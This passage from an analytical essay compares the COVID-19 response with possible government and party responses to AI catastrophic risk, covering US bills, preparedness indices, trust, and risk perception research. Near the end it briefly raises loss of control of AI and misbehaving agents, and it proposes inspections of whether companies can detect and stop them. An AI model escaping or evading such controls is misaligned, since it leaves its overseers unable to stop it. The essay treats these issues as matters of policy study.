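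The senators also had different reasons for their votes. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians in Tennessee, whose voices AI can imitate. Many Republicans dislike the federal government overruling the states on any issue. The vote shows that the parties can unite to block a measure on AI, but it is weak evidence that they could agree on what to do about catastrophic risk.

The three bills before Congress in December 2026 are a better test of partisan division. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones. Democrats lead two of them, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act in the House and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act in the Senate. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, while Schiff's would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI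 Act, is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. Although about two-thirds of Republican voters think the government does too little, very few Republicans in Congress have publicly backed these plans.

A moderate gap between the parties could do more damage to the response to AI than to the early response to COVID-19. State governors could close schools and restaurants by emergency order in 2020, but a national system for licensing or testing AI needs a law, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. With 47 Democrats and 53 Republicans, as after the 2024 election, a bill that every Democrat supported would still need 13 Republicans, or about a quarter of them.

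Each party is also split. In September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced systems to government tests before release. The same month, the Republican Ted Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Among Democrats, Nancy Pelosi opposed California's SB 1047, although a fellow Democrat had written it. These splits make it possible to build a majority from both parties, but they also give party leaders a reason to avoid votes on AI bills, since a vote would expose the disagreement.

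### The issues that only AI raises

Some of Wei Dai's extra issues have already caused disputes that had no counterpart in the pandemic. The clearest example is the dispute over the political values of AI systems, since a virus has none. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy what he called "woke" AI models.

Control of AI has also caused a serious conflict. In early 2026, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its model for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Yet in the May 2026 poll that Axios reported, Anthropic's reputation differed by only one point between the parties. A public fight with a president does not always divide his voters from everyone else, though many people may not have heard about this one.

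The moral standing of AI systems has divided the parties much less so far. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, about one American adult in five thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient ones. Idaho and Utah have passed laws to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons, but neither party has made the issue a national cause. That could change as people form closer attachments to AI systems.

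The trade-off between long-term safety and short-term costs may be the most serious of the four. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of Americans polled in September saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Ortutay and Sanders similarly found that Republicans and Democrats gave similar weight to keeping AI under human control, but Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment.

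So the parties largely agree that AI is dangerous and disagree more about what to give up to make it safer. Few voters have had to give up anything yet. Wallace and colleagues found a partisan gap in deaths only after every adult had to decide whether to get vaccinated. AI could also become much more partisan once people lose jobs or savings because of a safety law, so Wei Dai may turn out to be right about AI, though not because of the length of his list.

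### Rivalry between countries

COVID-19 divided countries from one another, as well as political parties. Rich countries bought most of the first vaccines. In January 2021, the head of WHO complained that 49 richer countries had given 39 million doses while one of the poorest had given just 25 doses. This was unfair and probably led to many deaths. But countries were competing for a remedy, and the race to produce it meant everyone could have it sooner. One country's vaccinations could also help its neighbours a little by slowing the spread.

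The United States and China are competing to develop AI, the source of the danger, and a faster race leaves less time to make it safe. The two governments have begun to discuss the risks, but their rivalry also affects politics at home. An American politician can oppose a safety law without denying that AI is dangerous, just by saying that the law would help China.

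## Does the danger decide, or the society that faces it?

By early January 2021, Peru had lost about 2,320 years of life to COVID-19 per 100,000 people, while New Zealand had lost fewer than ten (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19*). Both countries faced practically the same virus, so the virus can't explain the gap.

Kulveit's five explanations for a good early response were a well-informed adviser, experience with SARS, trust in institutions, technology, and a government that could do many things at once. He thought that in an AI crisis the advice and technology could be better, experience with SARS would be irrelevant, and trust and the ability to govern could change in either direction.

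Researchers have no score for the quality of a president's advisers, so comparisons between countries leave out the first item on his list. Having experts is not enough. The United States had a highly regarded public health agency, but according to Tang and colleagues, the country's leaders doubted the pandemic and sidelined the agency. The other items are easier to measure.

### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

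The Global Health Security Index appeared in October 2019, just before the pandemic. It gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It also covered their health systems, their compliance with international rules, and wider risks such as ineffective government. The United States came first and Britain second. Vietnam and China, which did much better in the first wave, came 50th and 51st.

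Early tests made the index look misleading. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 (on a scale from −1 to 1) between countries' scores and their deaths per million people, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths. A good index should have produced a negative correlation.

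But countries with weak health systems miss many deaths, and some recorded only one in 50 or 100. They also tend to have young populations, and the virus killed far fewer young people than old. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They started from estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that nobody recorded as COVID-19. They then divided each country's total by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

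ratio = excess deaths / sum over ages of (US death rate × number of people)

Suppose the American death rates are 10 per 1,000 old people and 0.5 per 1,000 others. At those rates, the expected number of deaths in a country of a million people is 975 if 5 per cent of them are old and 2,400 if 20 per cent are. If two such countries each lose 2,000 people, their crude death rates are the same, but the ratio of actual to expected deaths is about 2.1 in the younger country and 0.8 in the older one.

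This adjustment reversed the result. The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and −0.39 afterwards. When they also adjusted for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio about 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports a similar reversal. Over the first 300 days, a score ten points higher was associated with about 3 per cent more reported deaths, but with 10 per cent fewer deaths after corrections for missing data and age.

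However, the link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations that developed the index.

The index may partly measure wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker within the group of advanced economies and within the group of emerging economies. Much of the pattern was therefore a difference between richer and poorer countries.

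The answer also depends on when researchers look and which countries they include. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger European Union countries and Britain, the correlation between index scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. A briefing from PHCC, a public health research centre in New Zealand, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but not in islands. Islands could keep the virus out regardless of how good their laboratories were.

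Only the index's "risk environment" category, which covers government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence in government, among other things, still predicted lower mortality with all three sets of estimates. Among 57 high-income countries, the United States ranked first on the whole index but 30th on risk environment, and 40 of the others had lower age-adjusted mortality. American laboratories and plans were excellent, but states acted separately and early rules slowed the spread of testing.

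### How much trust mattered

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries up to the end of September 2021. The study measured separately how many people caught the virus and what share of them died, and adjusted for things governments could not quickly change, such as age, income and season. A dozen measures of preparedness, including the index, had no meaningful link with either outcome. Ledesma and colleagues used mortality estimates from the same institute and reached the opposite conclusion, perhaps because they looked at total deaths and made fewer adjustments.

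Trust was a better predictor of infections. Countries where more people trusted the government, or agreed that "most people can be trusted", had fewer of them. Bollyky and colleagues estimated the effect of raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust, which is higher than in about three-quarters of countries. If the link is causal, this would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9 per cent for trust in government and by 40.3 per cent for trust in other people (plausible range 24 to 51 per cent).

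That is a big effect, but it may not all be due to trust. People trust each other less in countries with more inequality and corruption, and either of those could have made the pandemic worse. The infection figures are also estimates, because most countries never tested enough people to count infections directly. Trust made no difference to the share of infected people who died, and age mattered most there.

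Chang and colleagues found a smaller effect using different data. Countries one standard deviation higher in trust in government had roughly a tenth fewer cases and deaths, about a third of the effect they found for experience with SARS. Studies using different methods therefore support one of Kulveit's guesses, though none of them can prove that trust was the cause.

Even after adjusting for geography, season and income, Bollyky and colleagues could not explain about 61 per cent of the variation in infection rates. Some of that is probably error in the estimates. The rest could come from things that nobody measured, including luck and whether the right person was present when decisions were made.

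### More than one way to succeed

Chen and colleagues doubted that any single factor would explain how heavy the losses were, so they looked for combinations of five conditions: a slow response, earlier epidemics, many old people, a dense population and high income. Four combinations tended to go with heavy losses and four with light ones. No single condition was necessary or sufficient.

Japan and Croatia were wealthy and responded quickly, and they had light losses even though they had been through none of the earlier epidemics in the study. Cuba and Romania were poorer and had many old people, but they had experience of epidemics and acted quickly. Britain, Spain and Sweden had money and experience but acted late and had heavy losses. Chen and colleagues concluded that a fast response always works well, whatever a country's income or experience.

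"Always" is too strong, because each of those two successful combinations is based on only two countries and the study relied on reported deaths. It included Bolivia as an example of a country that acted late but suffered little, with about seven years of life lost per 100,000 people. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 had killed more than 4 in every 1,000 Bolivians by September 2021, so the low figure probably reflects uncounted deaths.

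The study also counted a country as experienced if it had recorded any cases of SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola. By this measure, Britain was as experienced as South Korea, and Chile's outbreak of Zika, which mosquitoes carry, counted as practice for a respiratory virus. It is therefore unsurprising that experience, measured this way, did not reliably help.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Researchers can also keep the society the same and vary the danger. From the late 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether people could control their own exposure. Slovic summarised the results in *Science* in 1987. Hazards that scored high on one quality tended to score high on certain others, so two dimensions accounted for most of the differences in the ratings.

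The first was dread, which people feel when a hazard seems uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and when those at risk did not choose it or do not benefit from it. The second was unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible and poorly understood by science, or when its harm is delayed. Handguns scored high on dread but were familiar. Microwave ovens were unfamiliar at the time, but few people dreaded them. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both.

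Dread mattered most for policy, because the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts judged risk mainly by expected deaths, so they often disagreed with the public. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated nuclear power the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

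Slovic also explained why some small accidents have large effects. A train crash may kill many people and change little, because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter rules and higher costs for the whole industry, because people took it as a sign that experts did not fully understand their own reactors.

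An AI accident could have the same effect, so it may not take a disaster to change policy. AI is new, its developers cannot always explain what it does, and most Americans are concerned that it could threaten human survival. But people choose to use AI, and many like it, which should reduce dread.

Slovic's dimensions describe how people judge a danger once they are thinking about it, but not how long they take to start thinking about it. In February 2020, COVID-19 was new and potentially catastrophic, yet many people still compared it to flu.

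### What Americans want the government to spend money on

People can dread a danger and still want to spend public money on something else. In Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2019), 3,000 Americans compared 100 dangers to life, two at a time. Depending on the question, they chose which danger had killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to its victims, which the federal government had more responsibility to reduce, or which it should spend more on. A danger's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which people chose it.

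These voters mostly knew which dangers killed more people, although many scholars had assumed that voters' priorities look odd because voters get the facts wrong. They picked the deadlier danger 72 per cent of the time, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. But they gave the death toll little weight. With the other ratings held constant, a danger that scored ten points higher on harm scored only about one point higher on spending. Ten extra points for unfairness added about four points to spending, and ten for government responsibility added more than three.

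Terrorism ranked third for spending but 51st for deaths, about level with bicycle accidents. People considered it more unfair to its victims than anything except child abuse, and more of a government responsibility than anything except nuclear war. The pattern was similar among Republicans and Democrats, although they disagreed about particular dangers such as climate change, which Democrats ranked sixth for spending and Republicans ranked 69th.

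Friedman notes that the results are correlations. Some people may call a danger unfair because they already want the government to fight it. The death toll also mattered to some extent, since cancer and heart disease came first and second for spending. And people can learn roughly how many others die of cancer or in car crashes from what happens around them, but they have no such experience of an AI catastrophe, so they may judge its size much less accurately.

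Friedman's results still suggest that campaigners on pandemics and AI may persuade more people by arguing that the victims would have had no say, and that only governments can protect them, than by stressing how much harm is possible. Campaigners often assume that people will demand action once they realise the scale of that harm. In a follow-up survey, people were more likely to hold the government responsible for dangers that affect many citizens, that individuals cannot fight alone, and that it can reduce without restricting civil liberties. Lockdowns clearly did not meet that last condition, whereas inspecting an AI company's data centre restricts hardly anyone.

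People may agree that reducing a danger is the government's job but not want to pay much for it. Nuclear war ranked first among 100 dangers for government responsibility, but only 21st for spending.

### How difficulty and ability combine

The research on countries and the research on dangers are compatible, because a danger's features determine how hard it is to respond well, and a society's features determine how well it copes with a task of that difficulty. Suppose governments' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Almost every government succeeds against a danger that requires an ability of 5, and almost all fail against one that requires 95. If a danger requires 50, half succeed, and the quality of a country's government matters a lot.

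The year-2000 bug seems to have been fairly easy to handle, since even Italy got through it without much preparation. COVID-19 was moderately difficult, which is why governments' results varied so much. Kulveit was therefore right that the range of responses showed a good one was possible, but Wei Dai was also right that this is little comfort if AI is much harder to handle.

The features of a danger and the features of the society facing it are partly linked. Unfairness is a society's judgement about a danger, and two parties in one country can judge the same danger very differently. The danger also determines which of a society's strengths are useful. Being an island helped against a virus but would not help against software. AI safety tests need the cooperation of a few companies rather than of almost everyone, so public trust will probably matter less than it did for COVID-19, and the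 government's ability to understand and check those companies' work will probably matter more.

### When only a few governments and companies matter

In a pandemic, a government that responds well protects its own people. If one in five of the world's roughly 195 governments does so, the people of 39 countries benefit. Preventing a loss of control of AI may be a weakest-link problem, in which case an excellent response in New Zealand would not protect New Zealanders from a system built in California. The strongest AI systems come from the United States and China. If safety depends on both governments responding well, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of doing so, the chance that both do is 4 per cent.

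Mau's point about chips is an exception, since Taiwan and the Netherlands could use their place in the supply chain to influence larger countries. A small country could also write a good law that larger ones copy.

The pandemic records of the two most important countries, the United States and China, are a poor guide to how they would respond to advanced AI. The United States did badly despite its top score. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that China had about one infection per 1,000 people by September 2021, the lowest rate of the 177 countries. But China achieved this with lockdowns and border controls, and success with those is little evidence of whether its officials could recognise a dangerous AI system or would stop a Chinese company from building one.

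With so few governments involved, individual leaders and advisers matter more. Kulveit had reason to think the advice could be better, since many people have been studying AI risk for years. But it is hard to know whose advice to follow. Amodei and Sacks give opposite advice, and a president might not find out who was right until too late to change course.

The companies also differ from one another, as governments did in 2020. Several publish detailed plans for handling dangerous models, but the experience with pandemics suggests that such plans are weak evidence of preparedness. Britain had the world's second-highest preparedness score. It had also written a plan for a coronavirus pandemic after SARS, but according to Tang and colleagues, the plan later went missing. OpenAI likewise had not put known methods of control in place before the Hugging Face attack. To judge whether a company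 is prepared, inspectors should test whether it can detect and stop a misbehaving agent.
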